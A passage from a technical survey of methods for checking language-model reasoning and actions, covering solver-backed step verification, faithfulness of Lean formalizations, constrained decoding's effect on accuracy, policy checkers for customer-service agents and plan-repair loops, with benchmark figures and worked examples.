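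These figures probably overstate SymStep's advantage. The researchers read SymStep's answers from its table, but they needed a parser to extract the other methods' answers from text. With the larger Claude Sonnet, the parser missed wordier answers, so the baselines scored zero. Some of Haiku's zeros look doubtful too. Haiku answered all 15 problems from a law school admission test directly, but was scored as solving none of the 18 ZebraLogicBench puzzles that have only two houses. Logic-LM was also limited to one call per puzzle and could not repair its code.

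A further test, with three runs on each of six puzzles, measured the effects of hints and checking separately. The model solved the puzzle in 72% of runs with checking alone and in every run with hints, even when the scaffold didn't report contradictions. In most of the failed runs, the model had stopped making progress without making a contradictory claim. So most of the gain came from directing the model to the next useful cell, which the scaffold could do only because it tracked the possibilities. Gains also depend on the task. On a set of eight arithmetic word problems, the model solved every one with just an ordinary reasoning trace.

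SymStep checks only whether a claim is consistent with earlier claims. In a grid puzzle, the table starts with every option open, and the clues affect it only through the model's claims. If nothing accepted so far rules out Alice having the cat, SymStep will accept a made-up claim that she has it and then reject the true claim that Bob does.

### Backtracking at the first failed step

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stronger test, checking whether each step follows from its premises. The model writes every step in three parts: the facts and earlier conclusions it uses, any background assumption, such as "a father is a parent", and the new conclusion. A model translates these into formulas and can retry a limited number of times if the solver cannot read them. The solver then looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

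Each step gets a score,

score = λ × (premise check) + (1 − λ) × (solver result),

where λ sets the weight of the two parts. The premise check is 1 if the facts come from the problem, the background assumptions are acceptable and all the premises can be true together. Otherwise it is 0. The last condition is needed because contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so the solver would accept anything. The solver result is 1 if the conclusion follows. It is 0 if the premises imply the opposite or if the translation never becomes readable. A step that the solver cannot decide gets partial credit.

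If a step's score or the running average falls below a threshold, the scaffold discards the step, shows the model what failed and has it continue from the last accepted step. Partial credit is meant for steps that are too hard for the solver. But the claim that Diana scored higher than Bob also seems to qualify, since the premises imply neither the claim nor its opposite. Whether the scaffold accepts such a step depends on the thresholds.

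Hu and colleagues compared LogicTrack with ordinary reasoning traces on eight benchmarks and seven models, most of them small. For GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The largest gain, from 54% to 80%, was on ProofWriter, a test of deduction from stated facts and rules. Elsewhere the change was often small, and sometimes accuracy fell. On LogiQA, a set of reading and logic questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%, even though the share of its steps that did not pass the solver fell from 46% to 16%. That lower failure rate is expected, because LogicTrack selects steps that the solver accepts.

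The researchers also tried each half of the score alone on SARA, a set of questions about tax law. GPT-4o-mini started at 60% and reached 71% with the premise check alone, 73% with the solver alone and 73% with both. Llama-3.1-8B started at 53% and reached 62% to 64% in all three cases. Since either half alone gave nearly the full gain, some of the gain may come simply from redrawing doubtful steps with feedback.

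### Bad steps and bad translations

When a step fails the solver's check, either the step or its translation may be wrong. LogicTrack counts both cases as unverified, along with steps the solver could not decide. On ProntoQA, a benchmark of simple deductions about invented categories, Gemini-2.5 got 99% of the answers right, but 64% of its steps went unverified. GPT-5-nano got every answer right with 11% of its steps unverified. This is probably because Gemini wrote its steps in a form that was harder to translate or check, not because its reasoning was that much worse.

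Cao and colleagues found that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces that reached the right answer, compared with 52.4% in traces that reached a wrong one. They take this as evidence that models often reach correct answers through faulty logic. The same doubt applies here, since some of the disproved steps may have been sound but translated incorrectly. Either way, a single check is weak evidence about the final answer. About 61% of steps escape disproof in traces with right answers and 48% in traces with wrong ones, so a step that passes multiplies the odds of a right answer by only about 1.3.

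Cao and colleagues trained models to write a formal check after each step and read the result before continuing. To make the training data, they took traces with correct answers, had a model write code for each step and predict its output, and then ran the code. They kept the examples where the prediction matched the actual output. If the difference was minor, a model rewrote the step to agree with the output. A match shows that the model could predict what the code would do, but the code may still not express the original step. Rewriting the step to fit the code could also hide a mistranslation.

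Still, the method improved the answers. The researchers compared models trained with and without formal checks on 500 questions from each of three areas.

| Area | Correct without formal checks | Correct with formal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 219 | 291 |
| Mathematics | 163 | 243 |
| General | 166 | 213 |

After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model beat earlier methods by an average of 10.4%, and the 14-billion-parameter model beat them by an average of 14.2%. The formal checks include executable code as well as logic formulas, so part of the gain in mathematics may come from more reliable calculation.

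A translator that reads the model's trace may also change the problem to fit it, for example by leaving out a constraint that the trace breaks. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by having a model extract the facts and constraints from the user's prompt before any translator reads the trace. In the Lisbon example, the model would record "three nights" before a translator reads the €240 figure.

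Unlike LogicTrack, VeryTrace checks a trace only after it is complete. A second call then turns the trace into a sequence of typed steps. For a COMPUTE step, a program redoes the calculation and compares the result with the stated value. For a DEDUCE step, the translation must name the premises and a pattern of inference, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". The program also checks that no step relies on a later claim and tests every constraint it can execute. A language model judges the rest, such as everyday inferences. The generator receives a list of errors tied to particular steps and repairs the trace. Zhong and colleagues report higher accuracy on competition mathematics, robot planning and puzzles about family relationships.

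Translating research-level material into formal statements often fails. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) attempted to translate 398 results from theoretical computer science into Lean. Each statement had to compile without `sorry` or untrusted axioms. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 then both had to agree that a translation back into English matched the original and that the statement was not trivially true. Only 221 (55.5%) passed, and the benchmark still labels them provisional.

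The original text may also be faulty. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks to test whether models can translate them faithfully into Lean. It flags 18 that were false as written or lost necessary context during extraction. A faithful translation of a false statement can't be proved, and a model that corrects the statement without saying so hasn't translated it faithfully.

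### A certified wrong answer

Suppose the Lisbon hotel's terms say that guests may cancel free of charge "only if" they booked the flexible rate. The travellers booked that rate and ask whether they can cancel for free. The rule makes the flexible rate necessary but not necessarily sufficient, since the hotel might also require two days' notice. Someone translating the rule into formal logic could easily reverse it, so that booking the flexible rate guarantees free cancellation.

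| | Correct translation | Reversed translation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If cancellation is free, the rate is flexible | If the rate is flexible, cancellation is free |
| Fact | The rate is flexible | The rate is flexible |
| Opposite of the conclusion | Cancellation is not free | Cancellation is not free |
| Solver's result | All three can be true | Contradiction |
| Answer to the travellers | The terms do not settle it | Yes, you can cancel for free |

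The solver is right both times. With the reversed rule, the formulas are well formed, the premises are consistent and the conclusion follows, so nothing triggers the scaffold to retry. Sampling more translations won't help if the model keeps translating "only if" as "if". A person who compares the formal rule with the hotel's sentence could catch the error. That is practical for a company policy that someone turns into code once and reuses, but not for thousands of steps translated as they come up.

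The same thing can happen in Lean. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes a hypothetical library in which `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3". Lean would correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumed that `IsPrime` simply meant "prime" would believe this of all primes, although it is false for 2 and 3. Testing the definition on a few known primes would expose the problem here, but few definitions in advanced mathematics have such simple test cases.

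In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), AI agents produced valid proofs of theorems weaker than the intended ones. Some statements assumed facts that the theorem was supposed to derive, and some definitions excluded objects that the theorem should have covered. The project relied on human reviewers to compare the mathematical plan with its intended meaning.

### OpenAI's August 2026 proofs

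On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Most were on problems that had been open for decades. The proofs contain no `sorry` and use only Mathlib's three standard axioms, and OpenAI supplied the settings for a second kernel to recheck them. The theorems are therefore true as stated in Lean. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much a person would have to read to find out what was proved.

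The proofs take up 20.6 MB. The statements, which OpenAI put in separate files, take up 55.6 KB, about 0.3% as much. But these short files introduce 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorems. The file on the closest vector problem, which underlies some modern cryptography, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, a standard class of computational problems. The proof shows that the problem is hard under those definitions, so a reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. Other files are much simpler, and two introduce only three definitions each. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the files longer, because many people have already examined those definitions.

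One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra built from an infinite group determines the group. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, which seemed to be machine-written, and others found an apparent error in its group theory. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks later, when Kallel and El Louadi completed their study.

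They describe it as a disagreement over whether certain lemmas about the property apply to the groups that OpenAI constructed. But the Lean statement includes the property with its standard definition, and the kernel has checked the proof that the formal groups have it. The kernel cannot check whether the statement's 22 local definitions together express Connes's conjecture. The file is only 223 lines long, but reading it requires knowing both Lean and the theory of these algebras, and few people know both. OpenAI's own records list the work as "agent-reviewed", which means that AI agents reviewed it, though a person may also have read the statements.

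Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program could close this gap. To check that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program would first need a formal version of the question, and we would then have to ask whether that version was faithful. At some point, somebody has to judge what the words mean. The argument rules out a proof of faithfulness, but not useful checks that sometimes err, such as *TCSAlgBench*'s model reviewers.

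Human experts make these errors as well. The Flyspeck project produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres. A later reader noticed that a constant in one of its bounds could be different for each packing, because "for every packing" came before "there is a constant". The intended claim needed a single constant for all packings.

In May 2026, OpenAI's earlier disproof of a conjecture about points at equal distances had a smoother reception. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different outcomes to this human check. Their evidence is two cases from one company, which differ in subject and difficulty.

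### Proving properties of compiled code

Agreeing on what a statement means is easier when the statement is only that a program will not crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned these tests into theorems about all inputs up to a certain size, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked Claude's proofs.

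According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. A report in Russian, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the proofs' length as about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

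The guarantee has clear limits:

- It applies to a mathematical model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. A build of the same library for another type of processor is a different binary.
- It leaves out faults that arise from multithreading, from code that the program loads while running, and from misbehaving hardware.
- It covers only the listed entry points, and it says nothing about other kinds of bugs. An image decoder that turned every picture into a blank rectangle would satisfy a no-crash theorem.

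Stronger properties take more work to specify. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the code of the Signal messaging protocol keeps messages secret and authenticates users, under precise definitions of both. The proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, whose correctness the kernel cannot check.

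Both projects work on the machine code itself, so no model has to translate the program into a simplified description first. That translation is a weak point in other work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 formalised a software toolkit, mostly in Lean, and produced 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but a proof about the model's description of the code cannot establish that the code is correct. An Ethereum Foundation analysis of a different Lean project, the verification of a virtual machine called SP1, lists the assumptions behind the proofs, including the project's translation of the official processor specification and the consistency of the machine's memory.

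Builders can test such assumptions even when they cannot prove them. OpenNET reports that in the same Anthropic study, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. Such a test can expose errors in the formal account that the proof would never reveal, but only in behaviour that the random programs exercise.

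## Turning rules and requirements into constraint checks

People usually state requirements in ordinary sentences, such as "spend no more than €900" or "refund cancelled orders to the original payment source". A program can test a requirement like this if it can read and compare a few specific values. This takes much less work than the proofs in the previous section because the program checks only one answer or action at a time, not all possible cases.

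### Form, content and order

To write a check, a builder has to decide which values the rule depends on, where the program can read them, which comparison shows whether the rule is met, and when the check must run. These choices depend on whether the constraint concerns the form of an answer, its content, or the order of events. The table refers to JSON, a standard text format that stores data in named fields.

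| Constraint on | In the Lisbon example | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The plan is valid JSON with a price for every item | The text of the plan |
| Content | The prices add up to at most €900 | The plan and the true prices |
| Order | The travellers approve the price before the agent pays | A log of what has happened so far |

Constraints on the order of steps are the easiest to get subtly wrong. Before the agent pays, the program must check that the log contains an approval and that the approval came after the last price change. Otherwise, travellers who approved a €770 plan could pay €890.

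### Removing forbidden tokens

Software can enforce form while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a grammar, which defines the strings that the model may produce. Before the model picks each token, the decoder finds the tokens that the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability / *Z*,

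where *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. If a reply must begin with an opening brace, and the model gives the brace a probability of 0.2 and "Sure" 0.7, the decoder removes "Sure" and the brace becomes certain.

Rescaling can also change what an answer means. Suppose a scaffold prompts a model to say whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the grammar allows only "Yes" or "No". The model lacks this information. It gives "No" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, but 99% of the time it would continue to "No information available". It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1 and would always stop there. The decoder checks only the next token against the grammar, so it returns "No" 90% of the time. Without the grammar, "No" would make up only 8% of the model's complete answers that are either "Yes" or "No" (0.009/(0.009 + 0.1)).

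Grammar-aligned decoding methods aim for the 8%. According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), sampling exactly from the distribution that gives this figure is intractable, so practical methods approximate it. In the museum example, adding "Unknown" to the grammar is a simpler solution.

### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with several structured formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems in free text, but only 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with particular fields. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so parsing errors can't explain the drop. In another task, joining the last letters of four names, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply with the provider's JSON mode switched on put the answer field before the reasoning field,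 so the model answered before it had reasoned. Strict formats did better on classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, chose more accurately among 49 diagnoses.

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt, who works at .txt, a company that sells structured-output software, objected that the prompts were not equivalent. One JSON prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" without naming a tool, format or fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran three tasks with Llama-3-8B. Structured output scored 78% against 77% for free text on the math problems, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so the four-point lead there amounts to six questions. These results are good evidence that structured output does not lower scores much, but only weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

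A grammar can still do harm if it leaves no room for reasoning. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if it may write only "yes" or "no", it must answer in one step. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this restriction, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve certain problems for inputs of every size, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problems differ, as most experts believe. It covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs, so it does not apply to a JSON format that begins with a free-text reasoning field.

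The CRANE method lets the model reason freely until it writes an opening marker, such as `<<`. The decoder then enforces the grammar until the closing marker. On word problems whose answer is a formula, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38% with CRANE, compared with 29% both when the grammar was enforced throughout and when the model reasoned freely with no grammar. Free reasoning often produced formulas with syntax errors, while enforcing the grammar throughout produced well-formed formulas that were wrong.

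In 2026, Lee and colleagues measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and some improved. But enforcing an unfamiliar format could still lower accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score dropped by 59 points when the decoder forced it to use XML, another format with named fields. In some replies, the answer field contained only a plan to solve the problem.

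Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that lost almost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON cut its accuracy on hard mathematics from 89% to 53%. Lee and colleagues asked only for a reasoning field and an answer field, but Fan's prompt also required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing. When Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 81%. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing on these problems. On competition mathematics, even Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96% to 91%, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

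The most recent study, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), kept the prompt and requested format the same and only switched enforcement on or off. Across open models of up to 32 billion parameters, enforcement matched or improved accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that enforcement cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the reasoning is already fixed and the grammar allows that answer, because each step divides the answer's probability by a *Z* of at most 1.

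That proof counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so it doesn't show that enforcing a format can make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the museum is open on Mondays, so "Yes" is correct. Without enforcement, the model writes "Yes" 10% of the time, a bare "No" 0.9% of the time, and otherwise something the scaffold can't read. With enforcement, it still writes "Yes" 10% of the time but writes "No" the other 90%. Accuracy is 10% in both cases, but precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, drops from 92% to 10% because the unreadable replies have become readable wrong answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the same danger for small models as "wrong answer, valid schema".

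The later studies suggest that enforcing a format usually reduces accuracy only slightly, while making a model reason inside a demanding format can reduce it a lot. The usual remedy is to let the model reason first and format the answer afterwards. In Fan's tests, Haiku's accuracy recovered from 54% to 82% with this approach. Lee and colleagues found that using a second call for formatting significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Reasoning first is especially important for agents. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as a tool call, the model wrote no reasoning beforehand, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

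### From a refund policy to a program

A grammar can enforce simple content rules, such as that an answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999, but it can't check that a refund goes to the right card, because that depends on how the customer paid. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs to check rules that depend on such facts. Given the policy, a description of the task and a list of the agent's tools, the model writes a checker for each rule and a map of which tool calls should trigger which checkers. It does this once, before the agent starts work. For the telecom policy described below, this cost about $2.

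One of their examples is a shop's rule that refunds for cancelled orders must go to the payment source. The checker could look like this:

```python
def check_refund_mode(order_id, payment_source, refund_target):
    if payment_source is None or refund_target is None:
        return "unknown", ""
    if refund_target == payment_source:
        return "pass", ""
    return "fail", f"Refund order {order_id} to {payment_source}."
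```

checks_before = {"cancel_order": [check_refund_mode]}
```

Suppose a customer paid with `card_1`, and the agent calls `cancel_order` with `paypal_2` as the refund target. The scaffold holds the call, finds the checker in the map and runs it. The comparison fails, so the scaffold blocks the cancellation and sends the message to the agent, which can try again with `card_1`.

Even this short program can go wrong in several ways:

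- **The rule may be incomplete.** Elsewhere in the same paper, the shop's policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card. The checker above would block those refunds, which is a false rejection. It needs the list of the customer's gift cards and a second condition.
- **A value may be wrong.** In *interwhen*, the payment source can come from the agent's reasoning trace. If the agent has misremembered it, the checker compares the refund with the wrong card. Reading it from the order database is safer.
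- **A value may be missing.** The checker then returns "unknown", and *interwhen* lets the agent continue. For an irreversible action, a builder may prefer to block the call until the value is available.
- **The map may have gaps.** If the shop has a separate tool for returns that also issues refunds, the checker won't run there unless the map lists that tool.

In a variant that uses Lean, the model writes the rule as a formal specification, then writes the checker and a proof that the checker agrees with the specification on every input. A person only has to compare the specification with the policy. The researchers did this for all 20 rules in the telecom policy and found no mismatches. Like other Lean proofs, this one can't reveal anything the specification leaves out, such as the gift cards.

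### The missing rules in the telecom test

Bhat and colleagues tested the checkers on *τ²-Bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Its telecom tasks include topping up a customer's mobile data. In solo mode, the agent has the customer's details from the start and uses all the tools itself. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, an open model, with token use relative to the run without checks.

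| Source of the checks | Tasks completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.2% | 100% |
| Written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Policy and past traces | 71.1% | 97% |
| Policy, past traces and the user's request | 87.7% | 97% |
| The same three sources, with Lean checkers | 83.8% | 112% |
| The user's request only | 38.7% | 112% |

The written policy added about 10 percentage points, and rules learned from traces added another 29. The checkers were written and run the same way in both cases, so the main bottleneck was how much of the benchmark's requirements the rules covered. For instance, the policy allowed an agent to add at most 2GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2GB. An agent that added 1GB passed a correct check of the written rule but failed the task. The Lean result supports this, since checkers proven to match their specifications did no better than Python checkers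 that people had validated by hand.

The last 17 points came from checking that the agent had done everything the customer asked for. A policy describes what an agent may do, but it doesn't list a particular customer's requests, so an agent can follow every rule and still leave the job unfinished. A small model therefore lists the actions the request calls for, and the scaffold checks that the agent has completed them before the conversation ends. Without the other checks, this one raised the score by only 6.5 points, perhaps because listing the right actions is of little use if the agent keeps carrying them out incorrectly.

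To find the missing rules, the researchers ran the model without checks on ten tasks and studied its traces. They then corrected the policy text and had the checkers regenerated. According to the appendix, the ten tasks came from the training split and did not overlap with the evaluation set. However, the researchers also report telecom results on 114 tasks and in one analysis call them "all 114", which leaves some doubt about whether the ten were held out. Any overlap could explain at most 8.8 of the 29 points gained, even if all ten tasks were among the 114 and the new rules turned each from certain failure into certain success.

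A greater concern is that the tasks are similar, because the generator in *τ²-Bench* builds them from a small set of reusable parts. A rule learned from ten tasks therefore probably applies to many of the others. Ten traces from a real help desk, where requests vary more, would probably reveal a smaller share of the missing rules. Some of the gaps may also be faults in the benchmark, since EvalScope's *tau2 bench* documentation lists more than 75 task fixes in a later release.

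The benchmark also gives no credit for following some of the rules. One rule requires the agent to run certain checks before it changes a customer's data plan, but the score depends only on whether it makes the right change. An order check that enforces this rule may leave the score unchanged, or even lower it, while still doing what the company wants. Bhat and colleagues measured compliance directly for two rules they could verify from the logs, and it rose from 62% to 100%.

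### Vague rules and over-blocking

Some rules, such as "Prioritize customer satisfaction", don't specify a condition that a program can test. Others sound precise but leave part of the condition undefined. AgentSafetyBench, a benchmark of tasks that may lead an agent to act unsafely, lists failures to avoid, such as calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, instead of providing a policy. A model that turns this example into code has to decide what information each tool needs. If it chooses a long list to be safe, the checker will also block harmless calls. In the Lisbon example, the checker might block a hotel reservation until the travellers supply passport numbers, although the hotel doesn't ask for them.

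Bhat and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B on this benchmark with checks based on the list, then added checks for risks in each user's request. Other models judged safety and helpfulness.

| Checks | Safety | Helpfulness on tasks with a safe solution | Helpfulness on tasks with no safe solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 98.2% | 72.3% |
| From the list of failures | 58.3% | 95.4% | 64.7% |
| From the list and the user's request | 72.3% | 89.3% | 59.2% |

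The decline in the last column is desirable, because the agent should not complete a task it can't do safely, but the decline in the middle column is a drawback of the checks. With both sets in place, safety rose by almost 24 percentage points, while helpfulness on tasks the agent could have completed safely fell by 9. The researchers attribute this loss to checkers that are too cautious when the rules are vague. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe action could do. More false alarms may be acceptable for an agent that can delete files than for one that answers questions about opening hours.

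Rewording the rule can reduce the conflict. "Before reserving a room, obtain the dates, the number of guests and the travellers' approval" gives the checker definite conditions, and a person can easily see that a passport number isn't one of them. A builder can also run the checkers on past cases that staff handled correctly. Any action the checkers block in those cases is a false rejection, and the failed check shows which rule to fix.

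## Checking a finished answer and sending it back for repair

A scaffold can block a wrong refund and tell the agent what to change, and it can treat a finished answer in the same way:

1. The generator writes a complete answer.
2. Programs test the answer against every constraint.
3. If it passes, the scaffold returns it.
4. If it fails, the scaffold adds the violations to the prompt and asks for a new answer.
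5. After a fixed number of failed rounds, the scaffold stops and returns nothing.

For the Lisbon plan, the message might be "The hotel costs €360 for three nights, not €240. The total is €1,010, which is €110 over budget." The generator could then drop the boat tour, which brings the total to €890.

### How LLM-Modulo works

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design for this loop. It calls the verifiers critics, each covering one kind of requirement. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether a plan fits the budget. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and may themselves be language models. The system returns a plan only if it passes every hard critic. Otherwise, a controller merges the critics' reports into one new prompt. It can join the reports, have a model summarise them, or vary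 the prompt to get a different kind of plan. People help to write the rules and clarify the request, but they don't take part in the rounds of checking and repair, because someone who keeps prompting a model may end up solving the problem for it.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) shows one such exchange. A user wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. A format critic runs first, because the other critics can't parse a malformed plan. The others then find two errors in GPT-4o-mini's plan: the chosen room requires a longer stay, and the breakfast on day 3 isn't valid or isn't in the data. The controller sends the model a new prompt containing the original request, the rejected plan, both errors and an instruction to correct the plan.

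A solver could search for the plan itself, but only if someone first expressed the whole problem in the solver's language. Critics only have to test a plan, and a developer can add a new critic without changing the others. Like any verifier, though, critics depend on the generator to propose a good plan.

### Whether models can plan without help

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can neither plan nor verify plans on their own. They noted that models do a fixed amount of computation per token, and believed that models mostly retrieve approximate versions of plans seen in training. If so, models would be no better at checking plans than at finding them, even though checking is easier, because retrieval is no more reliable for easy problems.

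Much of their evidence came from two kinds of puzzle in *PlanBench* (2022). In Blocksworld, a hand restacks coloured blocks one at a time, and in Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 Blocksworld puzzles when the prompt included one example. They then made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which kept the logic but disguised the words, so that "pick up" became "attack", for instance. GPT-4 solved only 4% of these puzzles.

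Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new tasks in eight domains. Its Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
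| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so similar tasks in its training data may have helped. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names. The claim that models can't plan is out of date. There is still a strong case for checking their plans, since even Gemini found no valid plan for 115 of the tasks.

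In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two recent models on the older benchmarks. Without help, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld puzzles and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. They also built a scaffold in which the model translates the puzzle into a formal planning language and repairs the translation over up to four rounds, and a program does the planning. With the scaffold, GPT-5.4 solved 100% and Gemini still solved 97%.

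The trip planning results are harder to interpret. Without the scaffold, Gemini scored 98% and GPT-5.4 scored 5%. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5 counted it only in the city of departure. If GPT-5.4 did the same, its low score partly reflects a different reading of the rules. The scores also depend on a language model grader, which varied by as much as 12 points when it graded the same set of answers three times.

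Current models still struggle with more detailed travel requests. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46% of 533 solvable tasks. It usually got the facts and the timetable right, but met all of the traveller's needs only about half the time.

### Gains on older models

The best-known results for the repair loop come from tests of GPT-4. For each kind of puzzle, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 that the model had failed at the first attempt and gave it up to 15 rounds of feedback. VAL, a program that checks plans against the puzzle's rules, reported the errors.

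| Puzzle | Failures repaired | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 82% | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 70% | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 7.0 |

The 82% is the share of GPT-4's Blocksworld failures that the loop repaired, though Kambhampati and colleagues later described it as GPT-4's performance on Blocksworld. If those failures were typical, including the puzzles GPT-4 solved on its first attempt gives an overall success rate of about 88% for Blocksworld, 74% for Logistics and 14% for Mystery Blocksworld.

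Gundawar and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on four scheduling tasks. TravelPlanner asks for a full itinerary within a budget. The other three tasks are ordering visits to several cities, meeting friends around a city, and finding a time slot that is free in several calendars. Each table cell shows the share of problems solved with direct prompting, then with up to ten rounds of the loop.

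| Task (number of problems) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (180) | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning (1,600) | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning (1,000) | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every score rose, by 6 to 37 points. The largest gain was GPT-4o's on trip planning, where it had initially scored below the smaller GPT-4o-mini. One possible reason is that the feedback showed GPT-4o how the benchmark counts travel days.

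Even with the loop, at least three quarters of TravelPlanner requests ended without a valid plan. *TriFlow* (2025), also using GPT-4o, produced valid plans for 91% of the same 180 requests. It retrieves the relevant facts, builds the plan in stages and then allows up to eight rounds of refinement. A better first draft may therefore help more than extra rounds of repair.

### When the scoring code is also the critic

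Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own scoring code as their critics, so the same rules were used to accept a plan and to score it as correct. Their claim that every plan the system returns is guaranteed correct depends on that overlap. The experiment shows how well models repair plans when the checks match the requirements exactly, but not what happens when builders have to discover the requirements themselves. In the telecom test, rules missing from the written policy accounted for much more of the gain than the policy did. If the critics miss some errors, each further round of repair also gives a wrong plan another chance to pass.

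The comparison with direct prompting is also uneven. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) explains that TravelPlanner scores plans partly on commonsense requirements without giving the model explicit guidance about them. One such requirement is to choose a variety of attractions. A model in the loop learns about the rule after breaking it, while a model with only one attempt has to guess.

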